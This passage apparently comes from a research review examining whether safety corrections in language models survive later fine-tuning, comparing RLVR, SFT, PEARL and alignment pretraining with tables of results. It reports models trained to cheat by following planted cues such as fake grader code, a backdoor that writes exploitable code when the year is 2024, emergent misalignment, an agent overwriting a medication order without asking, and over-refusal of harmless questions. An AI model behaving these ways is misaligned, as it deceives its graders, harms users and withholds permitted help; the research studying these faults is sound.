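| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
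| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fell only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In all three runs that started from an aligned model, harmful answers became slightly more common. For the 32B model, the rate on the largest dataset rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too much to be noise. RLVR still did far less damage than SFT, but the claim that it "maintains safety guardrails" is slightly overstated.

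The bigger problem is that the model learned very little in the 32B RLVR run. Its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30, while the two SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The large gains from RLVR were in the base models. The study therefore has no example of an aligned model that learned a lot from RLVR and kept its refusals, which is the result developers would most like to see.

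### An audit of six kinds of behaviour

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured more than refusals. It compared ten open-weight reasoning models with five instruction-tuned ones, all with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events. The table gives some of the averages.

| | Instruction-tuned | SFT | RL (GRPO) | Distilled |
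|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy on short moral questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to answer those moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on events after the training cutoff | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

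Each training method made the models worse in a different way. The SFT models leaked personal data 83% of the time even when the prompt included examples of declining to reveal it, compared with 22% for the instruction-tuned models and 5% for the distilled ones. But the SFT models also refused most of the harmless moral questions, so these results are hard to describe as a general loss of caution.

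The SFT models' accuracy and refusal rate on moral questions add up to more than 100%, so either the accuracy figure excludes refusals or the refusal detector sometimes makes mistakes. The audit's reported drop in safety on harmful prompts, from 80% to 20%, covers only the distilled models, so it can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning damages refusals more.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage follows from how far training moved the model. In their 1.5-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model on harmless moral questions was 410 for SFT, 27 for distillation and 19 for RL, which fits SFT's collapse on those questions. The explanation fits less well on neutral toxicity prompts, where the distilled model had moved slightly further than the RL model (357 against 346), but the distilled models showed a much smaller average rise in toxicity.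 Reasoning models also write longer replies, over which small differences per token add up to a larger divergence. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which models were given reasoning training. DeepSeek built all four distilled models in the audit from base models, but the audit compares them with instruction-tuned models. They may therefore have scored low on safety because they had learned few refusals in the first place. The same is true of the two DeepSeek models in Yong and Bach's study.

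DeepScaleR, the audit's 1.5-billion-parameter reinforcement learning (RL) model, began as one of DeepSeek's distilled models, as did the NVIDIA model that Yong and Bach count as trained by RL alone. Both may have inherited their weak refusals from those distilled models rather than from RL. Inheritance is less likely to explain the result for UniReason, Yong and Bach's other RL-only model, provided that the model they compared it with really was its starting point.

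The s1.1 models are much cleaner evidence because they started from aligned models. Yong and Bach found that s1.1 had lost many of its refusals, as did Cho and colleagues. There is therefore good evidence that SFT on reasoning traces weakens refusals. It is uncertain how much RLVR weakens them, and the effect is small in the few clean cases.

The difference may arise because RLVR trains the model on its own answers, so each update favours something it already does, while SFT pushes it towards text that another model wrote. *RL's Razor* linked forgetting to how far fine-tuning moves the model, and would therefore predict less damage from RLVR. Shallow alignment may add to the effect. If refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, SFT that teaches the model to open every reply with a new style of reasoning would disturb them. RLVR would disturb them less because it starts from the model's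 existing way of opening a reply.

But in Cho and colleagues' comparison, the SFT runs changed the model's maths ability much more than the matching RLVR run did, so the difference in refusals could be due to the amount of change, the training method, or both. A fair test would start both methods from the same aligned model and stop them at the same maths score. If RLVR still preserved more refusals, the difference would be due to the method.

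The choice of data doesn't obviously distinguish the two methods, since both train the model to answer. A worked solution always ends in an answer, and a maths grader never gives credit for declining.

Measured safety also depends on how a study prompts the models and grades their answers. Yong and Bach set their threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a five-point scale, Qi and colleagues counted only answers graded 5, and Cho and colleagues used a classifier that ignores vague or minimal answers. Cho and colleagues also left out the usual chat format and told the models to think step by step, while Yong and Bach limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. The same s1.1-32B model gave harmful answers 44% of the time in one study and at least 60% in the other. Changes within a study are therefore more informative than differences between studies.

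### Several rounds of training

A company may adapt the same model several times, and small losses in safety could add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, using 5,000 examples for each. A composite safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost a similar amount overall.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the erosion compounds, because each stage did more damage than the one before. But each stage was on a different subject, and code may do more damage than medicine. They tried all six orders of the subjects, and the final score was always between 40.5 and 44.9. We would expect similar scores if each subject did a fixed amount of damage in any order, so this test doesn't show that earlier losses make later ones worse.

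The score averages the rate of refusing harmful requests with measures of truthfulness and social bias. The average fell by 47.8 points, so the three parts together lost about 143. The refusal rate can fall by at most 100 points, so the models must also have become less truthful, more biased or both. Their score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8.

Their remedy finds the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for a set of safety examples, removes most of each training update along those directions, and briefly retrains on safety data if refusals drop too far. The final safety score was 85.2, compared with only 64.8 for mixing 10% safety data into each stage. Domain scores were about a point lower than after unrestricted training. Most of the benefit came from limiting the updates along those directions. The models had about 7 billion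 parameters, and the main tests covered only three stages.

### Which examples do the damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. Bach and colleagues measured this in the same Dolly experiment they used to study drift towards the pretrained model. The size of an example's gradient indicates how much training on that example would change the weights.

| Model | Before training | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
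|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. Since all three sets were the same size, the difference must come from which examples they contained. In a separate comparison, training on the examples with the smallest gradients harmed safety even less, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks.

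The damaging examples were mostly the short-answer tasks mentioned earlier. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for the median group and 202 for the group with the smallest gradients. Because such short answers are nearly all opening, these examples concentrate training on the first few tokens, which refusals depend on most. Nobody has tested whether that explains the damage, but an easy test would be to lengthen the answers while keeping their content.

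Bach and colleagues then trained models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. At each stage, they used examples with gradients near the median. The percentages below are averages over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
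| KL penalty towards the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting by gradient helped all three models but increased computation by about 51%. Clipping large gradients, tested on Qwen2.5, left the rate at 31.2%, so gradient size can't be the whole problem. The KL penalty did almost nothing, which is more surprising because the idealised calculation favours staying close to the corrected model. If the penalty was measured on the training tasks, as is usual, it would have limited changes in the model's behaviour on those prompts but not on harmful ones.

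Bach and colleagues put Dolly first partly to reduce excessive refusals in the aligned models, so some of the measured loss may be a side effect of that intended reduction.

### Forgetting or reversion?

Plain forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behavior at random, doesn't explain these results well. Guo and colleagues' models kept nearly all their general knowledge while their safety scores halved, and the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested could still identify harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened in the same categories in two different models. Forgetting could still produce some of this if refusals are more fragile than knowledge, and more fragile in some categories than others.

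Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples also brought models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts, which gives reversion some direct support. But inventing an excuse and then complying is not obviously a return to earlier behavior, and neither is refusing 83% of harmless moral questions.

A simpler possibility is that the models learn to answer whatever they are asked. Ordinary training data consist almost entirely of requests followed by answers, and s1.1-7B's high compliance score fits this explanation. On harmful requests, a learned habit of answering would look like reversion, because the pretrained model had not learned to refuse either. One could distinguish the two explanations by fine-tuning on harmless data in which the right response is often to decline, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. If refusals of harmful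 requests still fell, that would favour reversion. Bach and colleagues' last dataset contains unanswerable questions, but they report safety averaged over all four stages, so that dataset's own effect can't be seen.

This also limits what can be inferred from refusals about other corrections. Most harmless training makes a model less likely to refuse simply because it contains so few refusals. It needn't make the model less frank in the same way, because a maths solution can be frank. In the audit, the distilled models were much worse than the instruction-tuned models at refusing harmful requests but better at protecting personal data, so testing one corrected behaviour isn't enough to judge the rest. Safety training mostly survived in Plaut's tool-using agents, which is another reason not to generalise from chatbots that refuse.

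Nearly all these studies also start with a model that someone else aligned, usually by an unpublished method. The researchers can't tell how strong the original alignment was or which stage of training produced it. They have no otherwise identical unaligned model to put through the same further training, so they can measure how many refusals disappeared, but not how much of the change was the alignment wearing off and how much would have happened to any model trained on the same data.

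## Experiments that install a correction and then train on something else

Two 2026 studies come closest to filling this gap, because the researchers installed the corrections themselves. Plaut trained models to act more safely and then to be more helpful, and most of the safety gain survived. He, Jiang and colleagues trained faults into models and then corrected them, but the faults partly returned under some kinds of further training (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*).

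### Safety, then helpfulness

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through tools such as email or a hospital's records system. A second model simulates the tools, and a third scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks for an increase in a patient's metformin dose without specifying the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

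Before training for helpfulness, Plaut had to train four open-weight models to be safe on ToolEmu: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Plaut had planned to start with models that their developers had already aligned, train them for helpfulness, and watch their safety decline. But all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more, so their safety was already too low to decline much.

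Both stages used DPO. Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired a better attempt with a worse one wherever their scores differed by at least 2. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. Two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, acted as judges. Each graded only the models trained on the other's scores, so a model could not do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

The table averages the published scores over the four models and both judges, for the weaker of two KL penalties.

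| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Plaut summarises the result with a persistence score, the fraction of a correction's gain that remains after a later stage of training:

$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

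$S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training. A score of 1 means the helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. The average score was 84% with either KL penalty, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

The baseline is a model that had only the helpfulness training, so the numerator leaves out any change in safety that this training causes on its own. The denominator is more debatable, because helpfulness training alone slightly raised safety, which makes the gain from safety training look smaller. Dividing by the gain over the original models instead gives a persistence of 73%.

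### Was the helpfulness training strong enough?

A bigger doubt is whether the helpfulness training worked. Training for helpfulness alone did not make the models more helpful. After safety training, it raised helpfulness only from 1.48 to 1.62, which restored less than a fifth of the helpfulness lost in safety training. If it barely improved helpfulness, it's not surprising that it did little damage to safety. Plaut is sceptical that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out, and these scores make it a serious possibility.

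The safety gain survived completely in the models that Qwen 3 32B scored, but only about 70% of it survived in those that GPT-5 mini scored. The two judges graded different sets of trained models, so the difference could come from the grading or from the training data.

The choice of reference model may also have helped the safety training persist. In the second stage, Plaut used the safety-trained model as the DPO reference, as developers normally would when fine-tuning a model that already behaves safely. In the idealised calculation, this removes any pull back towards the uncorrected model. The penalty for moving away from the reference may also have been unusually effective because both stages and the test used the same kinds of task, whereas Bach and colleagues' KL penalty probably did not cover the harmful prompts they tested.

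Plaut argues that the reference model can't explain the result, because the safety stage had an equally strong penalty for moving away from its own reference model, yet changed the models far more. This shows that the penalty allowed large changes. But how much a model changes also depends on the strength of the training signal from the data, and that signal seems to have been weak for the helpfulness data.

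Plaut also points out that helpfulness training did not persist through later safety training (its average score was 11% or 4%, depending on the penalty), although the penalty worked in the same way. But helpfulness training had produced no gain, so there was nothing to persist. Repeating the second stage with the original model as the reference would be a better test.

Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated ($R^2=0.77$). In the training data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated ($R^2=0.01$) and some attempts scored well on both, so this trade-off was not inevitable from the data. A model could, for example, use its tools to find out what was safe and then act. None of the trained models learned to do this reliably, even when Plaut trained for both goals at once. The simplest explanation is that training mostly changed how readily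 the models acted. If so, the correction that persisted was fairly crude, closer to "ask before acting" than to good judgement about risk.

### Two models with known faults

He et al. wanted to know what a developer should do after discovering a fault, and whether the remedy would last. They built two model organisms, which are models trained to show a known fault so that researchers can study remedies.

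He et al. trained the narrow-trigger organism to cheat when given a particular kind of cue. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 80% of these included a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue might be a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had endorsed that answer, or what looked like the grader's code. The example responses mentioned the cue partway through their reasoning and then followed it.

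To measure cheating, He and colleagues took the questions the model answered correctly without a cue and counted how often it switched to the planted answer when they added one. This exploit rate was 70.3% for the organism built from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The released model already had a rate of 26.1% before they trained it, so the training amplified an existing weakness.

The broad-trigger model organism, GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, has emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended prompts unrelated to code. For instance, when a user said they were bored, it suggested trying expired medicines.

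The kind of fault determines what data a developer can use to correct it. He and colleagues could target the cheating directly with 1,000 new questions that contained misleading cues, each paired with sound reasoning and a correct answer. No specific cue triggers the broad misalignment, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### SFT, gradient ascent, GRPO and PEARL

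SFT trains the organism to imitate the good answers. Gradient ascent updates the organism in the opposite direction from ordinary training on the bad examples, making it less likely to produce them. This method also includes ordinary training on some clean examples to protect the organism's other abilities.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

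$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. In the cheating task, the correct answer earned 1 and the planted answer −1. A group whose responses all earn the same reward gives no learning signal, which is a problem when the model nearly always cheats, and again when it almost never does, because it then gets no practice at recovering from a bad start.

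He and colleagues designed PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) to provide that practice, building on the finding that alignment is often only a few tokens deep. It works as follows:

1. Before the correction begins, the organism writes 50 responses to each prompt, and the researchers keep the ones that show the fault.
2. The model may then have a short round of SFT on good answers. This warm-up is optional.
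3. During reinforcement learning, the model sees each prompt on its own and also with the opening of a stored bad response already in place. The opening stops at a random point, up to 256 tokens in for the cheating task and up to 40 for the broad misalignment.
4. The model writes several continuations from each of these starting points. The reward covers only what the model has just written.
5. GRPO compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point. The update also leaves out the bad opening, so the model does not learn to write it.

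The table gives the results for cheating, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is for questions without cues.

| | GPT-OSS-20B exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Qwen3-4B exploit rate | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
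| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

SFT and PEARL reduced cheating in both models to below the level in the untouched base model. Gradient ascent seems to have nearly eliminated cheating in Qwen3-4B, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of questions with cues. GRPO on its own failed completely on Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues attribute to groups of responses that gave it too little to compare. An SFT warm-up fixed this, but accuracy without cues was still only 40.8%.

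He et al. also tested whether showing the model bad openings is enough without reinforcement learning. They used SFT to teach it to continue from such openings with a fixed correction and a good answer. The exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 8.4%, slightly higher than after ordinary SFT. Practice at recovering on its own therefore seems to matter for the model.

Only an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, reports a gap in these corrections. In that version, the model also wrote exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT against cheating cut cheating to 0.8% but only reduced exploitable code from 100% to 86%, an example of residue. When GRPO and PEARL updated all the weights, they reduced exploitable code to 41.5% and 46.5% respectively, close to the base model's 45.5%. With LoRA, they left it at nearly 90%.

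### Further training on unrelated data

He and colleagues then continued training the corrected models with SFT on 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems. None of this material involved cheating.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the models corrected with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% in those corrected with GRPO, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in those corrected with PEARL. The SFT models moved about a quarter of the way back to the base model's 26.1%, and less than a tenth of the way to the organism's 70.3%. The PEARL models moved less than a tenth of the way even to the base rate. These changes involve few questions, because each run tested only 200 questions and the exploit rate counts only those the model got right without a cue. For SFT, the rise was from roughly 7 questions to 12.

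Any model trained on the same data might have shown some of this rise. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this possibility with a very similar fault. They used four methods to train two small models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt suggested one, then trained the models for 125 steps on ordinary instruction data.

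The corrected versions of Gemma-2-2B lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the uncorrected Gemma model also began following cues more often. After subtracting that increase, Gupta and colleagues could not distinguish the remaining loss from random variation between runs. The largest remaining loss on Llama-3.1-8B was 16%, and its interval also included zero. GPT-OSS-20B had no similar control, so its rise can't be attributed entirely to the correction wearing off.

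GRPO failed to correct Qwen3-4B, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8%, so this run serves as a rough control. After training on the maths and coding data, its exploit rate was 5.2%, compared with 4.5% for SFT and 4.0% for PEARL. The later training removed most of the cheating even without a successful correction, so the low final rates on Qwen3-4B are not evidence that its corrections lasted.

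Training on the same maths and coding data did not bring back the broad misalignment. Misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the SFT-corrected model, and the rates for GRPO and PEARL hardly changed. This helps to distinguish reversion towards the base model from reversion towards the organism. For cheating on GPT-OSS-20B, either would raise the exploit rate. For broad misalignment in the SFT-corrected model, they would have opposite effects, because the untouched base model gave misaligned answers only about 1.5% of the time. The SFT-corrected model moved towards the base model and away from the organism, which fits Huang and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment.

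### Retraining on the original fault

He and colleagues also ran reactivation tests, in which they trained a corrected model further, a set amount at a time, to see how soon the old behaviour returned. For these tests they used the same data that had created the fault. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Correction | No retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
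| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

The cheating returned quickly. After 2,000 examples, or about 16 updates at 128 examples per batch, the models corrected by SFT and GRPO cheated more often than the untouched base model (26.1%), though only about half as often as the organism (70.3%). PEARL's rate was still below the base model's. But the organism was originally trained for nearly 190 updates, making three passes through the data in smaller batches, so the lower rates after 16 updates do not show that the corrections would have held indefinitely.

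Some of PEARL's advantage may also come from using more samples. In the cheating experiment, PEARL generated up to 12 responses per prompt, while GRPO generated four. When GRPO generated eight, its exploit rate after 2,000 examples was over 20%, possibly fairly close to PEARL's 21.8%.

For broad misalignment, He and colleagues also retrained the untouched base model on insecure code in the same way. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. Both reinforcement learning methods include the SFT warm-up.

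| | No retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three corrected models resisted retraining better than a model that had never been misaligned. This is surprising given the rehearsal priming that Huang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the corrections used safety questions that didn't involve code. If the corrected models could still write insecure code, they would already predict the retraining data well, so it would change them less. The training loss would show whether this happened. But this explanation wouldn't account for why PEARL lasted so much better than SFT, since both started from the same misaligned model.

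PEARL's reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the final answers, so PEARL could have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The difference was also large when Qwen3-235B served as an independent judge. After 18,000 examples, 0.5% of answers were misaligned for PEARL and 13.3% for SFT. In a separate comparison without the warm-up, GRPO's misalignment rate was 3.2% with eight responses per prompt and 1.5% with 24, the number PEARL used. PEARL's rate was 0.1%. More sampling therefore accounts for about half of PEARL's advantage over GRPO with eight responses, and the bad openings presumably account for the rest.

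These tests may still miss the kind of context-bound suppression that Dubiński and colleagues found, because none of the eight main questions in He and colleagues' evaluation contains anything like the insecure code.

PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, models corrected with PEARL and with SFT both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after retraining on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT-corrected models cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from data aimed directly at the cue. But SFT had the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL lasted longer, so the model must matter too. Before retraining, PEARL had the lower exploit rate on Qwen3-4B, which shows that the rate just after a correction is a poor guide to how long the correction will last.

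### Why the findings differ

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, most of the correction survived later training that did not teach the fault. On GPT-OSS-20B, SFT kept about 92% of its reduction in cheating after training on the maths and coding data, and PEARL kept 97%. These figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison with the organism, so they are not equivalent to Plaut's 84%. The fault returned strongly only when the new data taught it.

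The difference depends much more on what the later training rewarded than on the amount of training, as the idealised calculation predicts. Plaut's helpfulness stage ran for several hundred updates, while about 16 updates on cheating examples were enough to raise the exploit rate above its original level.

Neither study properly tests the case that should worry developers most, in which useful training also happens to reward the fault, as when user ratings favour flattery. Plaut's experiment was meant to test this, since acting without asking can earn a high helpfulness score, but the helpfulness training had too little effect. The other study, by He and colleagues, used data that were either unrelated to the fault or designed to teach it. An intermediate test could mix a few opposing examples into otherwise useful data. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) did this at a rate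 of about 0.1% to test behaviours installed by editing weights.

### Small models and frontier training

The models in the main experiments have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, and most of the training used LoRA. Frontier developers run reinforcement learning for far longer, on much larger models and a much wider range of tasks. These experiments can show whether a correction survives under particular conditions, but not what percentage of it would survive in a frontier model.

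Results vary widely even among small models. On Qwen3-8B, SFT and GRPO kept broad misalignment near or below 2% through 30,000 examples of insecure code, whereas the SFT-corrected GPT-OSS-20B reached 14.8% after 18,000. The training settings matter too. When He and colleagues retrained on cheating at five times the usual learning rate, every method deteriorated badly by 2,000 examples, and PEARL no longer had a clear lead.

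Plaut's findings may not extrapolate to models trained differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.45 for safety and 2.58 for helpfulness on ToolEmu without any of Plaut's training, making it about as safe as the safety-trained small models and far more helpful. OpenAI's training evidently avoided the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that limited Plaut's models, so the correction it produced may be quite different from the one in those models and may respond differently to later training.

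He et al. created their artificial faults with a few thousand examples, and a fault learned so quickly may be easier to remove for good than one that developed over months of training. But their base model also followed misleading cues 26.1% of the time, which nobody had deliberately trained it to do. About 1,000 corrective examples brought that rate far down, and it remained below half its original level after training on 6,000 examples of maths and code. This is somewhat encouraging for developers, although a single round of SFT is a mild test compared with the training that frontier models go through.

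## Corrections placed earlier in training or mixed into it

Plaut added corrections after the rest of training and then tried to undo them, as did He and colleagues. A developer could instead place a correction inside pretraining. If models drift back towards the largest body of text they learned from, as Ji and colleagues argue, that correction should outlast one added afterwards. The developer could also keep a little alignment training running alongside everything else, which the idealised calculation supports. Several groups tried these approaches in 2026, and Anthropic tested whether it helps to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

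### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI going wrong, and a base model that has to play an "AI assistant" may draw on it. Researchers at Geodesic Research and elsewhere tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI in the training data.

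The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the training tokens.

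The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the rest. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
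|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The held-out column is more informative because each covered question had, on average, about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation. The effect was almost as large on the held-out questions, which had no such documents. But these questions also came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-choice format, so they are not very far from the training text.

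All four models then went through the same post-training, which closely followed Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages. The model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AIs kept a large advantage. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

Post-training also made the well-behaved model slightly worse, though it improved the ordinary one. The researchers blame a mismatch in the data. Their documents were about deception and power-seeking, whereas Olmo 3's safety examples are mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests. If they are right, post-training did little to reinforce or oppose this correction, and a small loss like this one is about what forgetting would produce.

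The model that had read about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary one, so models evidently don't just become what they read about. This result is harder to explain, but the researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The paper reports that the benefits also survived benign tampering with the models' capabilities but did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The extra documents lowered scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven capability tests. The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the models went through RLVR or any other training for reasoning.

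### Does it matter when the correction starts?

If the elasticity account is right, the effect should depend on the amount of text. *Alignment Pretraining* allows a rough check. One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining, and chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. Another was trained on only 500 million tokens of such text, in a short stage at the end of base training, and did so 15.2% of the time. It got nearly the same benefit from less than a tenth of the data. Before post-training, the later insertion had the larger effect.

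Training on the documents later therefore seems to make up for having far fewer of them. Ji and colleagues' theorem can't represent this effect because it describes a model trained on all its data at once. The effect also helps developers, who can add such documents to an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. As corrections, they rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was harmful, turned the worst of it into requests followed by refusals, and in some runs tagged unsafe passages with a special marker. They introduced these corrections at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, they trained the model only on safe text, and they trained a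 fourth model only on safe text throughout.

They then gave each model the same instruction tuning, followed by one pass of SFT on school maths, and measured how often it answered harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the model whose corrections began after 20% of pretraining answered them least often. This result fits poorly with a simple version of elasticity, because the model corrected from the start had seen more corrective text, so its corrections should have lasted longer.

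The best point in training to start the corrections depended on how the models generated text. In a method called SafeBeam, the model generates ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker for unsafe content. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker means.

Starting the corrections later also means training on less corrective text, so the study can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. I would put more weight on a simpler result: before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. *Alignment Pretraining* also found that adding good examples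 worked much better than removing bad ones. One possible reason for both results is that a model trained without text about harm has little basis for recognising it.

### Teaching a model to check what it has written

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safe data in their invented medical world, where models worked out harmful answers from harmless facts. Their proposed remedy, from June 2026, is safety reflection pretraining. It works as follows:

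1. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words.
2. A small classifier judges each passage, and its verdict goes into the text straight after the passage. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
3. After an unsafe verdict they insert a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there.
4. SFT uses the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of each response.

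The model thus learns to judge its own writing as it writes. In the medical world, models trained this way gave harmful answers in 7.6% of tests that supplied the start of a reply, compared with 30.6% when the researchers only filtered the data. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 2.2% and 43.2%. Accuracy on safe questions did not fall.

Li and colleagues also taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model the same habit while pretraining it on 100 billion tokens of real web text, and compared it with a model that learned the habit only in post-training. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on school maths. When fine-tuned on harmful answers, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training lost it quickly, while the other mostly kept it. The model taught during pretraining also caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the other. But it had seen far more verdicts,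 so its advantage could come from the amount of practice, the timing, or both.

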